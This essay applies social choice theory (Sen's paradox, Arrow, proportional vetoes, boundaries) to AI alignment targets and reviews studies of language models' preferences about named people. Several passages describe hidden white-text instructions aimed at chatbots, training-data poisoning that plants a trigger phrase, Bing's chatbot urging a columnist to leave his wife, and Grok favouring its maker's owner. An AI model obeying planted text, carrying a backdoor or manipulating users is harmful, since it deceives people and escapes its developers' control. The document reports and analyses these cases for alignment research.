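The filter also gives an answer for Anna's and Ben's doors, but a strange one. Suppose both doors are red and each person refuses to let the other's wish about their door count. If the AI works out what each person wants for their own door by assuming the other door keeps its present colour, Anna wants blue and Ben wants red, so the AI paints Anna's door blue. If it applied the filter again the next day, Ben would want blue to match, and the AI would repaint his door. The day after that, Anna would want red. The AI would repaint one door a day forever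 unless its designers fixed the colours it uses for comparison. If they used the first day's colours, Anna would get her way because the doors happened to match when the AI started.

### Training one AI on everyone's feedback

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applied these ideas to RLHF, the standard way of training language models on annotators' comparisons. He asked whether a developer could train a model democratically, with annotators who represent its users, and still respect each user's private preferences. He concluded that a model aligned with everyone "will always violate certain private ethical preferences" of some user.

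Mishra uses two theorems. Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, any rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking must ignore some unanimous preferences, let people's views about a third option affect how it ranks two others, or make one person a dictator. Mishra concludes from this that there is no uniquely right way to combine annotators' preferences. His claim about private preferences depends on Sen's theorem, which uses the same three conditions as the book example.

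The word "always" is too strong. Sen's theorem shows that every rule fails for some set of preferences, not that it fails for the preferences people actually have. Mishra's own example doesn't produce the conflict. In it, a model can say that a political party is fascist (output 1), that it isn't (output 2), or that the matter is complicated (output 3). One annotator ranks the outputs 3, 1, 2 and the other ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that respecting individual preferences puts output 3 above output 1 and output 2 above output 3, which leads to an inconsistency. But the only preference the annotators share is for output 3 over output 1, so the model can give output 2 without violating anything. Sen's conflict would arise if the second annotator ranked the outputs 1, 2, 3. Someone who wanted to deny that the party was fascist would then have to prefer an output calling it fascist, much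 as Lewd prefers Prude to have the book.

The choice between these outputs is also probably not private. In Sen's theorem, a person is decisive between outcomes that differ only in that person's own affairs, such as the colour of a bedroom wall. If a model tells every user the same thing about a political party, no user has a special claim to decide what it tells the others. A developer could make the choice private by letting each user decide what the model tells that user. Sen's conflict could then arise only if users also cared about what the model told other people, as Prude would.

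Standard RLHF fails Sen's liberal condition for a much simpler reason, because it gives nobody the final word on anything.

Mishra recommends that developers disclose how they combine annotators' preferences and that they build models for particular groups of users instead of one model for everyone. With disclosure, people could at least see which rule had overridden their preferences. Smaller groups would probably contain less disagreement, but the theorem would still apply to them because it requires only two people.

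Later papers have focused more on the choice of aggregation rule than on Sen's private sphere. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites Mishra among its sources for concepts from social choice theory. Personalisation and several newer training methods make the aggregation rule more explicit than training on pooled labels does, though according to the survey some of this work has appeared only as preprints.

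*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses linear social choice, in which each person's score for an option is a weighted sum of the option's features. Its main theorem reduces maximising total welfare to a linear optimisation problem, which computers can solve efficiently. Developers can also add social goals other than total welfare.

Sen's conflict still arises when preferences are assumed to be linear. Suppose Prude's score falls by 1 if he reads the book and by 2 if Lewd does, while Lewd's score rises by 2 if Prude reads it and by 1 if Lewd does. These scores are linear and produce the rankings in Sen's example. The totals are 1 if Prude reads, 0 if nobody does and −1 if Lewd does, so an AI that maximises total welfare makes Prude read the book. This respects both men's preference that Prude read it rather than Lewd, but it takes away Prude's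 say over what he reads.

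## Weights, vetoes, boundaries and separate worlds

The consent filter protects Dave by changing which wishes the AI counts. Other designs count every wish, even the hostile ones, and protect him by giving him more votes, letting him block some options, limiting what the AI may do, or moving him to a world of his own.

### Weighting votes by stake

Dave has more to lose than anyone else in a vote about his own character, so perhaps his vote should count for more. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it. Someone whose house stands in the way of a new bypass would have more say over the route than someone who will drive along it once a year.

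Suppose Dave's stake is 1 and each of the other 8 billion people has a stake of 0.01. Their stakes add up to 80 million, so for Dave to win, the AI would have to multiply his vote by more than 80 million on top of the weight his stake already gives it. We should expect this because, in a choice between two options, weighting each vote by what the voter stands to gain or lose gives the same result as adding up everyone's utilities.

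The result is very different if a stake means an effect on a person's own life rather than the strength of their wishes. The others then have no stake in Dave's knuckles, so he decides alone. This seems closer to what Brighouse and Fleurbaey mean, since they write about people's interests. But the designers have to decide what counts as part of each person's own life, and an AI that gives no weight to wishes about other people's lives is already filtering preferences.

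Quadratic voting is a related method in which people show how much they care about a question by spending credits from a limited budget. Casting v votes on a question takes v² credits, so one vote takes 1 credit and ten votes take 100. In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used it to rank bills competing for money. It can help a minority that cares strongly. If 40 out of 100 people cast two votes each and the other 60 cast one each for the opposite side, the minority wins by 80 to 60.

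Quadratic voting, in which the cost in credits is the square of the number of votes, doesn't help a minority of one. With a budget of 100 credits, Dave can buy ten votes. If 8 billion other people each buy a hundredth of a vote, they get 80 million votes. Each of them spends a ten-thousandth of a credit, for a total of 800,000 credits. Dave would need 6.4 × 10¹⁵ credits to match them. The rising price that stops one fanatic from buying an election also stops Dave from buying enough votes to escape an outcome the others choose.

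### Vetoes in proportion to numbers

In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed giving every group the power to block a share of the options roughly equal to its share of the voters. With m options and n voters, a group of k people can block the largest whole number of options below mk/n. If three flatmates are choosing between four films, each can strike out one, and they watch the one that is left. A group has grounds to block an option if, by striking out that option and others, it can leave only options that all its members like better. Moulin proved that there is always at least one option that no group has grounds to block.

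This rule copes with both a united majority and a hateful few. Suppose an AI is choosing among a thousand possible futures. Cederborg's persecuted 49% can block 489 of them, so they are safe if fewer than 489 involve persecution and they prefer all the others. A hateful 1% can block only nine futures. The other 99% can easily block Hell, so the fanatics can't impose it or use it as a threat.

This veto gives one person among billions very little power. If the AI considers 80 billion futures, Dave can block nine. If he blocks the future in which the AI changes his character on a Monday, the AI can still change it on a Tuesday. Everyone else together can block all but eleven futures, which is enough to eliminate every future that leaves him alone.

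The rule also depends on how the AI counts options. If 60% of the futures on the list are slightly different versions of persecution, the 49% can't block them all, so whoever writes the list can use up a minority's vetoes by adding near-duplicates.

A proportional veto might work better in small groups that use AI to reach an agreement. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested such a system, the Habermas Machine, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It uses a language model to write possible group statements on a political question, predicts how each member would rank them, and chooses one with a voting rule. The rule always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, so a united majority can always get the statement it likes best. A proportional veto would give each member of a group of five a meaningful say by letting them block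 just under a fifth of the statements, although a language model could easily write more near-copies of a statement than one member could block.

### More caution about "yes" than about "no"

In his 2004 essay on CEV, Yudkowsky distinguished between preventing something and making it happen, writing that the AI should "be conservative about saying “yes,” and listen carefully for “no.”" He gave the example of an 80% chance that our distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this might be a poor reason for the AI to encourage people today to fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that already exist.

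On this view, the AI needs broad agreement to change Dave because it would have to act to change him. But if 8 billion people want the change and only Dave objects, agreement is nearly unanimous. Even if the AI required 99.9999999% of people to agree, more than eight people would have to object to stop it. The others could also describe their wish as a "no" to a world that contains someone who likes cracking his knuckles.

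Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky demoted this rule to one that humanity might adopt once CEV was running. He worried that a starting design that required compromise would be almost impossible to replace, because people would have to compromise on how to remove that requirement.

Another rule on his list, which might do more for Dave, is that the AI should set a few universal background rules, like laws of nature, and not optimise every detail of individual lives. An AI limited like this couldn't single out Dave, but it could still make it a law of nature that nobody enjoys cracking their knuckles. Yudkowsky left this rule out of the starting design too, because it was only a guess and would be hard to remove if it was wrong.

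### Limiting talks to Pareto improvements

A stronger protection is to let people negotiate only about changes that leave nobody worse off. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as Davidad, takes this approach in *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023). He thinks anyone proposing to transform the world with AI has an ethical duty to propose plans as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens. He would use Nash's bargaining solution to find such a plan, starting from the random-dictator baseline.

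Cederborg objected that this baseline had already given the fanatics control of PCEV. Davidad replied that his random dictator could choose only among Pareto improvements over a world without superintelligence. No dictator could choose to torture heretics, because that would leave them worse off than in that world. In Yudkowsky's example with the hateful 1%, the worst possible outcome for the other 99% is now worth 0 to them, so their baseline rises from −0.01 to 0.99.

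Dave is safe as well. If the AI changed his character, he would be worse off than if nobody had built it. If the AI leaves him alone, the others lose nothing, because he would have kept cracking his knuckles without it.

However, Cederborg argues in *A necessary Membrane formalism feature* that two people can leave the negotiators with no plans to negotiate over. Gregg would rather have no AI than one that neglects what he sees as its duty to punish heretics. Suppose somebody else feels the same way but considers Gregg a heretic. If the AI punishes Gregg, he is worse off, and if it doesn't, the other person considers the outcome worse than having no AI. So no plan that involves the AI is a Pareto improvement. Gregg alone may even be enough to rule out every such plan, since he vetoes any that spares heretics and any heretic who doesn't want to suffer vetoes the rest.

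One participant in that discussion replied that if people still felt this way after extrapolation, it would be fatal to every form of CEV, and the important thing would be to fail gracefully without creating an AI that tortures people. An empty list of options is a graceful failure if the AI then does nothing, but this is less reassuring if a less careful project launches its own AI in the meantime.

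Davidad's wording also allows exceptions, since he asks for plans "as close as possible" to Pareto improvements, both by people's own standards and from an impersonal perspective on well-being. A plan Gregg hates might still improve his well-being, so the designers could decide to ignore his objection. But then they would need a rule for whose objections to ignore, and excluding people entirely can be dangerous. Cederborg imagines a negotiation between only a fanatic and an altruist. The altruist accepts any plan that raises the average quality of life, so they could agree to make life wonderful for most people and terrible for heretics.

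Cederborg thinks that giving everyone a say over preferences about themselves would also fix this proposal, but that depends on what Gregg objects to. If he wants heretics to suffer, his wish is about them, and they can have the AI ignore it. But if he can't bear to live in a world run by an unethical AI, his wish is arguably about the AI, and he can still veto everything.

Even without people like Gregg, the rule protects whatever people would have had without the AI, including things they shouldn't have. A landlord who would lose his rents could accept something better in exchange. But a man who wants above all to control his wife might refuse any compensation if the AI would give her the means to leave him, so he could block it.

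### Boundaries around people

Designers could perhaps protect people without asking what anyone wants. In a series of posts that began in 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed that AI systems should respect boundaries. According to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), he means places where one region of the world is more or less causally separate from another. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard and a national border.

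Critch describes boundaries mathematically with Markov blankets, an idea from statistics. A Markov blanket around something is a set of variables that shields it from everything outside. Once we know the state of the blanket and of what is inside it, knowing about the outside doesn't help us predict what will happen inside:

P(inside next | inside, blanket, outside) = P(inside next | inside, blanket)

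For Anna, the inside would be her thoughts and feelings, and the blanket would be everything she senses and does. A parade in her street affects her thoughts only through what she sees and hears, so it leaves the blanket intact. Suppose we know her thoughts and everything she senses, but can still give only even odds that she will practise the cello tonight. If we could predict her choice perfectly by also looking at a machine next door, the machine must be affecting her brain in some other way, and one bit of information has crossed the boundary without passing through her senses. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* suggests using this leakage to measure how badly something has pierced a person's boundary.

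Davidad wants to use boundaries in a design that avoids sovereign AI. He would keep a superintelligence in a box and take from it only plans for limited tasks over a limited time. Before anyone carried out a plan, a computer would check a formal proof that the plan meets safety conditions, including that it doesn't violate people's natural boundaries. The design doesn't require the AI to value people for their own sake or to adopt anyone's wishes about Dave.

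Someone asked for specific examples of piercing a boundary, and Davidad gave these answers:

| What happens | Does it pierce your boundary? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Someone speaks and distracts you | Probably not | Speech reaches you through your senses in the usual way |
| Someone destroys all your food sources | Almost surely not | Nobody has touched you, so the AI needs separate goals such as providing food and water |
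| Someone has a cure for your fatal illness and doesn't share it | Definitely not | Failing to help isn't an intervention |
| Someone encases your house in concrete while you are inside | Probably | People can normally walk to nearby streets, and now you can't |
| Someone offers you a bad deal, knowing you'll accept because of an advertisement you just saw | Definitely not | They are exploiting a weakness they didn't create |
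| Someone shows you the advertisement | Maybe | It depends on whether the advertisement works like ordinary human persuasion |

Davidad admits that persuasion is a weak point. He suggests designers could forbid superhuman systems from communicating with people at all, which would avoid the problem but also rule out much of what people want from AI.

A boundary protects Dave from direct tampering, because an AI that rewired his brain would cross it. But if the others' wish is still one of the AI's goals, it can look for other ways to change him. It might arrange for him to meet charming people who hate the sound of cracking knuckles.

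Respecting people's boundaries is also sometimes not enough to keep them safe. Davidad expects that an AI with this limit could stop deaths from violence and pandemics but not from cancer, because cancer grows inside the boundary. One critic imagines an AI that runs the whole economy until people have forgotten how to look after themselves and then stops, so that everyone dies even though the AI respected their boundaries.

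Widening the boundary makes it harder to apply to everyone. A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* argues that any definition will either leave easy ways to torture or destroy someone or be unworkable. If Steve's boundary includes his entire state, for example, other people have to cross it all the time, and the AI needs to know which crossings he accepts. Steve's consent, rather than the boundary, then determines what is allowed. Another commenter correctly replied that nobody has proved this for every possible definition. Still, nobody has produced a definition that avoids the problem.

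### Extending the boundary to what the AI wants

Cederborg argues that an AI could hurt Steve without affecting anything inside his boundary. It could create minds that Steve would care about and torment them without ever telling him. His thoughts and experiences would be unchanged, so the AI wouldn't have pierced the boundary. It also wouldn't need to read his mind to learn whom he would care about, because someone who knew him before the AI existed could tell it.

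People will disagree about whether this hurts Steve, since he never finds out and his life goes on as before. Most parents, though, would say that someone who secretly tortured their child had wronged them as well as the child. The torment is also terrible for the new minds. A rule against tormenting any mind would close this loophole, and Cederborg agrees that designers could patch it, but he worries about the loopholes that only a cleverer AI would find.

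He proposes extending Steve's boundary to cover the AI's decision about which preferences about Steve to adopt, and calls this the Extended Membrane feature. It is essentially SPADI expressed in terms of boundaries. SPADI is the say he wants any alignment target to give people over preferences about themselves. If the AI never adopts a wish to hurt Steve, it has no reason to look for loopholes.

Cederborg still thinks ordinary boundaries may be useful against other dangers, such as an AI that does harm without aiming to hurt anyone in particular. A boundary might stop such an AI when Steve's influence over its preferences about him wouldn't, so the two protections could work together.

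Extending everyone's boundary to whatever they care about would bring back the problem of the monument, since two people can't both have the final word on how the AI treats it. Rights over adoption don't conflict in this way. We can picture them as a grid of switches, with a row for each person who has wishes and a column for each person the wishes are about. Among three people there are six switches for wishes about somebody else, and each person controls the two in their own column. The AI can obey any of the 2⁶ = 64 possible settings. Even with 8 billion people, no two would control the same switch.

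Some wishes are about more than one person. If Anna's mother wants Anna and Ben to marry, her wish belongs in both their columns. The AI can respect both Anna's and Ben's rights if each has only the right to make it ignore the wish. If each could also make the AI count the wish, their rights could conflict, because Anna might insist on counting it while Ben insisted on ignoring it.

People would also have to agree on this arrangement, or on any other. Critch has suggested that people might be able to treat boundaries as their fallback if talks about AI fail, as though everyone had agreed to this in advance. Cederborg replies that Gregg would never agree to a fallback that leaves heretics unpunished, and heretics would never agree to one that punishes them. Cederborg doesn't think it would help if they chose without knowing who they were, unless this turned Gregg into someone with a completely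 different morality. This is a good objection to any claim of unanimous agreement. It also applies to Cederborg's own proposal, but he doesn't claim that Gregg would accept it.

### A separate world for each person

People's wishes can conflict because they share a world. Yampolskiy (2019) proposes giving each person a simulated universe that suits them, which avoids having to combine the values of billions of people. He assumes that AI can accurately learn what each person values.

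Roko (2024), in *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, suggested a similar arrangement. Everyone gets a personal utopia and an AI Advocate that represents their interests, and people who want to live together can pool their resources. Basic rules that apply everywhere forbid unwanted torture, stop people from using their utopias as weapons, and require every new mind to consent enthusiastically to its own creation.

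Dave could crack his knuckles in peace in a world like this. But everyone else would still want him to stop, and each would now have a clever AI working for them. Cederborg's reply in the comments is about what these Advocates might do.

He imagines a man who doesn't want to hurt anyone but believes an ethical AI must punish heretics, including Steve. The man's Advocate can't torture Steve, so it creates OldSteve, the person Steve would have become in certain circumstances. OldSteve believes he has a moral duty to exist, so he consents enthusiastically. He also suffers horribly, but only because of how his own mind works, so nobody is torturing him. Steve would be horrified, because he considers OldSteve a version of himself. The Advocate can make many copies of OldSteve and keep them alive for a very long time without breaking a rule.

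Roko first answered that this would be a problem only if the Advocates were much more powerful than the AIs enforcing the rules. But Cederborg had assumed perfect enforcement, and the rules as written don't forbid what the Advocate does. Roko also pointed out that most human conflict is between people near each other, and that people in very isolated places hardly need police. This is a reasonable point about people, but an Advocate that believes it must punish heretics has a reason to go looking for them.

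Roko then suggested letting people give up their own resources to stop things they object to in other people's worlds. If someone spends a certain amount of resources on a computation, anyone else can prevent it by giving up the same amount, and the system destroys both amounts. Both sides lose resources this way, so they have good reason to negotiate.

Making people give up their own resources to destroy someone else's doesn't protect a person with many opponents. Suppose everyone starts with one unit of resources and Dave needs all of his to run his world. The other 8 billion people can shut it down if each gives up an eight-billionth of a unit. In Cederborg's version, ten people with modest needs kill nine others by destroying nine of their own ten units, then live happily on a tenth of a unit each. In the same way, a united 55% could give up 45% of the world's resources to wipe out everything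 the other 45% had, and keep the last 10%.

Roko replied that the system must forbid threats, as most countries forbid protection rackets. He also argued that if ELYSIUM had a rule against attacks like the majority's, a majority this hostile would use its resources to stop anyone from building ELYSIUM. Cederborg answered that the majority doesn't need to threaten anyone, because it can hurt the minority by using up resources it doesn't otherwise need. He also thought it unlikely that, before they had AIs to coordinate them, the same people would take great risks to block a version that protected the minority, since they would gain little they cared about.

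Roko's most interesting suggestion was a "cosmic block" that hides people from each other. The believer's Advocate wouldn't be allowed to have any goals for Steve, or even to know that he exists. This is close to what Cederborg asks for, since it removes Steve from another AI's goals. But the AI would have to wipe Steve from people's memories. Cederborg points out that this would mean deleting their memories of every conversation about him as well as every meeting with him, so two friends might no longer know why they once nearly stopped speaking. Steve's effects on his family, colleagues and classmates would remain, and a clever Advocate might work out from them that he existed.

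Blocking Steve wouldn't protect people like him. Roko noticed that the Advocate could invent someone similar, OldEve, and mistreat her instead. More generally, he expected most people to want a utopia full of other humans with themselves at the top. The others might have agreed to live there and still be worse off than they would be elsewhere. Banning the creation of new people would prevent this, but it would also deny those people lives they might have enjoyed. Roko concluded that there was no neat boundary and that informed consent came closest, but he didn't yet have a fully satisfactory answer.

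Separate worlds would protect existing adults from many ordinary conflicts, but they may not be good for children. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky worried that an AI which followed only a baby's own extrapolated wishes might turn the baby into a kind of super-infant that never became human, because the idea that babies should grow up comes from their parents. He also asked who would count as an individual. Somebody would have to decide whether chimpanzees got their own worlds before the AI assigned them.

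### One person with a veto

All these designs could fail in ways their designers didn't expect, so someone might want to check the result before it is too late. Yudkowsky's Last Judge would do this and return only a single bit, either letting the project go ahead or stopping it.

This could prevent an obvious disaster, since a judge who saw PCEV about to create Hell for almost everyone would presumably stop it. But suppose the judge sees a future in which 8 billion people have wonderful lives and the AI has changed Dave so that he no longer likes cracking his knuckles. The judge can only approve or reject the whole future, and can't ask for the same one with Dave left as he is. Most judges would probably approve it.

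The judge could also stop something good. Yudkowsky imagines how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to America in 2000. Even many opponents of slavery would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He expects any good future to contain something that horrifies us, so he wanted an unusually tolerant and open-minded judge. But a judge willing to accept shocking things for the sake of progress may also accept what the AI does to an unpopular minority.

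In a later online comment, he considered giving a veto to a larger group, the donors to his research institute. The AI would extrapolate and combine their wishes, giving more weight to those who had donated a larger share of their income. Dave would still have no say unless he had donated, and then he would be one of many donors.

Making everyone a judge would include him, but if each of 8 billion people had an independent one in a billion chance of rejecting a plan, it would pass only about 0.03% of the time. Gregg would also reject any plan that spared the heretics.

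## What language models have learned about named people, and what those people can do

The designs for protecting Dave are for AIs that nobody has built. But existing language models have learned from billions of remarks people have made about each other, and researchers have begun to test whether the models favour some people over others. When models have to choose between famous names, they choose fairly consistently. There is much less evidence that these choices affect what the models do.

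### How researchers measure a model's preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two briefly described states of the world they would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The 500 descriptions included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, because a model without a clear preference often picks the same letter every time. In such cases, GPT-4o tended to choose "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B".

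They then gave each outcome a utility that varies from one answer to the next along a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². The chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks x about 84% of the time. A good fit means that a single ranking explains most of the answers. The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples went round in a circle, with x chosen over y, y over z and z over x.

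To compare people, the researchers asked about different amounts of well-being for each of them, measured in quality-adjusted life years (a year in full health counts as 1). For each person X they fitted a curve to the utility of N years:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Two such curves give an exchange rate. Suppose the curves for Alice and Bob have the same slope, a, and Bob's is higher by 2.3. One year for Bob is then worth as much as e^(2.3/a) years for Alice. That is about 10 years if a is 1, but about 10 billion if a is 0.1. An extreme exchange rate may therefore only mean that the model hardly responds to extra years. An early version of the paper's chart included a rate of 6.4 × 10²¹, which is ten billion times the total years everyone now alive would live if they all reached 80.

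### Who came out ahead

GPT-4o's exchange rates put the education campaigner Malala Yousafzai first and Vladimir Putin last. Bernie Sanders, Oprah Winfrey, Joe Biden and Paris Hilton came in between, in that order, with Elon Musk and Donald Trump just above Putin. Musk and Trump changed places in a later version of the paper, so small gaps in the ranking are not very reliable. GPT-4o also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American, and other AIs above some of the humans.

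Mazeika and colleagues' abstract describes some models as "anti-aligned with specific individuals", but the exchange rates alone don't show this. A model strictly against Putin would prefer him to have fewer good years, so his curve would slope downwards. An exchange rate makes sense only if both curves slope upwards. In Russell's formula for caring about others, such a rate would mean a small positive weight on Putin's well-being and a larger one on Yousafzai's.

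*AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method on newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.3, and reports clear differences in whom the models favour. The models were given pairs of prominent people in technology, politics, media and AI, and had to say which person they would rather work for, whose growing influence they would welcome more, whom they trusted more to do the right thing, and whom they cared about more. Answers about trust are judgements of character, while answers about influence are closer to wishes about how somebody's life should go.

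According to the Center for AI Safety, which runs the dashboard, each model compared each pair twice, once in each order, without extended reasoning, and the researchers dropped any refusals. If a model refuses most of the comparisons involving a person, that person's rank depends on the few it answers. The scores come from the same Bradley-Terry formula that developers use for reward models, in which only the gaps between scores matter. Adding 100 points to everyone's score wouldn't change any predicted choice, so the ranking doesn't show whether a model likes everybody or nobody.

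One of the clearest examples of favouritism involves Elon Musk, who has unusual influence over the developer xAI. The Decoder's *Interactive demo shows AI models have opinions* describes a tool from the nonprofit CivAI that prompts models to pick their favourite person from Mahatma Gandhi and four technology executives. In ten runs, nearly every model picked Gandhi. Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1 picked Musk every time, and Grok 4.1 Fast's stated reason was that he had founded the company that built it. An older model, Grok 3, picked Gandhi. This doesn't show that Musk asked for the change, or that anyone made it on purpose.

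### Do these preferences hold up?

Models' preferences are consistent within the same kind of test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four subjects: religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-back choices overall, and at least 88.9% for every pairing of model and subject. Mazeika and colleagues had also found that translations, typing errors, different option labels and long stretches of irrelevant computer code made little difference.

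Clarifying the question can greatly change a model's answers. When a model is asked to choose between saving someone's life and receiving $30, it is unclear whether that person will die if the model takes the money. One critic reran the experiment with wording that made clear the people would otherwise die, and GPT-4o's preferences between religions and between nationalities became much weaker. Mazeika replied online that the models don't have a single utility function, and that letting them reason before they answer brings the exchange rates much closer to 1. He suggested thinking of the two sets of results as snap judgements and considered ones.

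The task a model is working on also affects its preferences. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, which answered either a bare question or the same question as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of outcomes stayed the same, but the median shift in exchange rates between outcomes was a factor of 2.47. If a model counts one life as worth two others when it answers the bare question, a shift of that size could raise the rate to about 4.9, or lower it to about 0.8 and reverse the preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, was the least.

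Trhlik and colleagues tested countries and general outcomes, so we don't know whether attitudes to named people shift as much with context. A preference for Yousafzai over Putin would probably hold in most contexts, but one for Sanders over Winfrey might not.

A preference can also be consistent without affecting behaviour. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility over 60% of the time, but these were only stated choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used the fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour.

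### Kevin Roose and the chatbots

In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for The New York Times, published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. The story spread widely, and Microsoft soon restricted the chatbot. In a passage quoted by Longreads, Roose says that for months afterwards readers sent him screenshots of other chatbots that seemed oddly hostile when his name came up. More than a year later, a version of Meta's Llama 3 wrote "I hate Kevin Roose" at the end of several bitter paragraphs after a user asked how it felt about him these days.

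Llama 3 had no connection with Bing, but Roose argues that models had learned from the coverage to treat him as a threat. This is plausible because many articles about him described a chatbot that misbehaved and was then restricted. However, a few screenshots don't show how often models gave such answers, and asking a chatbot how it feels about someone encourages a dramatic reply.

Roose tried to improve his reputation with the models and described the attempt in The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024). Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told him that chatbots are "highly suggestible" and that models can memorise text from the internet. Among other things, Roose used invisible white text on his website to tell AI systems how he would like them to describe him.

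This gives a person some influence over what a model learns, and a private person may have more than a celebrity because less other text mentions them. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents planted in the training data could make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. The number hardly changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Producing gibberish is a much simpler effect than disliking somebody, but an uncommon name might work as such a phrase. However, people hostile to Dave can plant documents as easily as he can.

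### A falsehood, an attitude and a goal

A model can state something false about a person, have an attitude towards them, or pursue a goal that concerns them. Each needs different evidence and a different remedy.

Fortune (2025) reports that Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill a third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened. The answer was terrible for Holmen, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT was biased against him, because language models produce plausible text that is sometimes wrong.

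The rankings of famous people and Llama 3's outburst are evidence of attitudes, but only in the sense that a model's answers consistently favour or disfavour somebody. To show that a model has a goal, researchers would have to see it act on its attitude when nobody has asked for its opinion. They could give an AI agent ordinary office work in which Dave's name sometimes appears, such as sorting job applications or booking meeting rooms. If the agent treated Dave worse than an otherwise identical applicant called Peter, the attitude would be affecting its decisions. If it also took extra steps to make trouble for Dave, across different tasks and against its instructions, we could reasonably say it had a goal about him.

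None of these studies ran such a test on named people, so they give evidence of falsehoods and attitudes but not of goals. In the terms used for Anna and her mother, the models have learned more than what people think of Putin, because their own answers reflect those opinions. But nobody has shown that they have adopted a preference about him in the full sense of working towards it. An attitude alone can still do harm, for instance if an employer uses the model to screen applicants.

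It is also unclear whose attitudes the models have learned. Larger models have more similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is because they train on much of the same text. Nobody has traced Putin's rank to particular authors or annotators, so he couldn't tell whose opinions to challenge.

### Personalised models and chosen juries

A reward model usually averages the feedback of many annotators, but it could instead learn from each person separately. In 2024 Sriyash Poddar and colleagues proposed a reward model that infers a user's tastes from a few comparisons and then scores answers for that user. If Dave likes blunt advice and Anna prefers gentle advice, the model can score blunt answers higher for Dave and gentle ones higher for Anna.

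But this kind of personalisation depends on who is using the model, not on who they are talking about. Dave's preferences determine how the model talks to Dave. When his neighbour asks what to do about Dave, who cracks his knuckles, the model follows the neighbour's preferences and may be more hostile to Dave than an averaged model would be. A developer could let Dave's preferences apply whenever his name comes up in other people's conversations. The system would then have to work out which Dave they meant, and his neighbours might learn things about him he would rather keep private.

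The inferred preferences may be unreliable too. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines systems that use a language model to turn someone's description of what they like into numbers. If a model estimates that a sofa is worth $300 to Anna and a chair $100, it should also estimate that she would want $200 to accept the chair instead of the sofa. The paper tests whether one stable utility function can reproduce answers like these, and concludes that the answers are inconsistent.

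Jury learning, introduced by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues in 2022, lets a developer choose whose judgement counts. The system predicts how each annotator would rate a comment, then draws a jury with the mix of people the developer has asked for. A forum for new mothers could give them half the seats on a jury that decides which comments are toxic. In the researchers' study, juries designed by content moderators changed about 14% of the classifications.

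A developer might be able to help Dave by reserving most of the jury's seats for people who crack their knuckles. But the developer chooses the jury, and the jurors' votes are only predictions based on ratings they gave earlier. Even if the developer gave Dave a seat on every jury that dealt with him, he would have only one vote in twelve.

### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 American adults to help write principles for a language model. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, trained a model on it, and compared it with a model trained on the company's own principles. The two sets of principles overlapped by about half. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories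 and did about as well on language and mathematics.

The method of choosing statements gives minorities some protection. The software sorted participants into groups that voted alike and multiplied the groups' levels of agreement, regardless of their sizes. A statement supported by 95% of a large group and 10% of a small one scores 0.095, while one supported by 70% of each scores 0.49. A small group can therefore keep a principle out. But the method protects only groups that the software finds, so it doesn't protect one man with an unusual habit.

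OpenAI reported on a similar exercise in August 2025. More than 1,000 people from around the world ranked possible answers to sensitive questions, and the company compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Their views mostly matched the document. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some of the wording, but it did not act on requests to allow politically tailored content and erotica for adults.

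These exercises changed what developers aim for, and most people can't show that their own feedback has done the same. But the exercises covered general rules and gave nobody a special say about themselves. An American adult had about a 1 in 260,000 chance of being among Anthropic's participants, and each participant was one of about a thousand.

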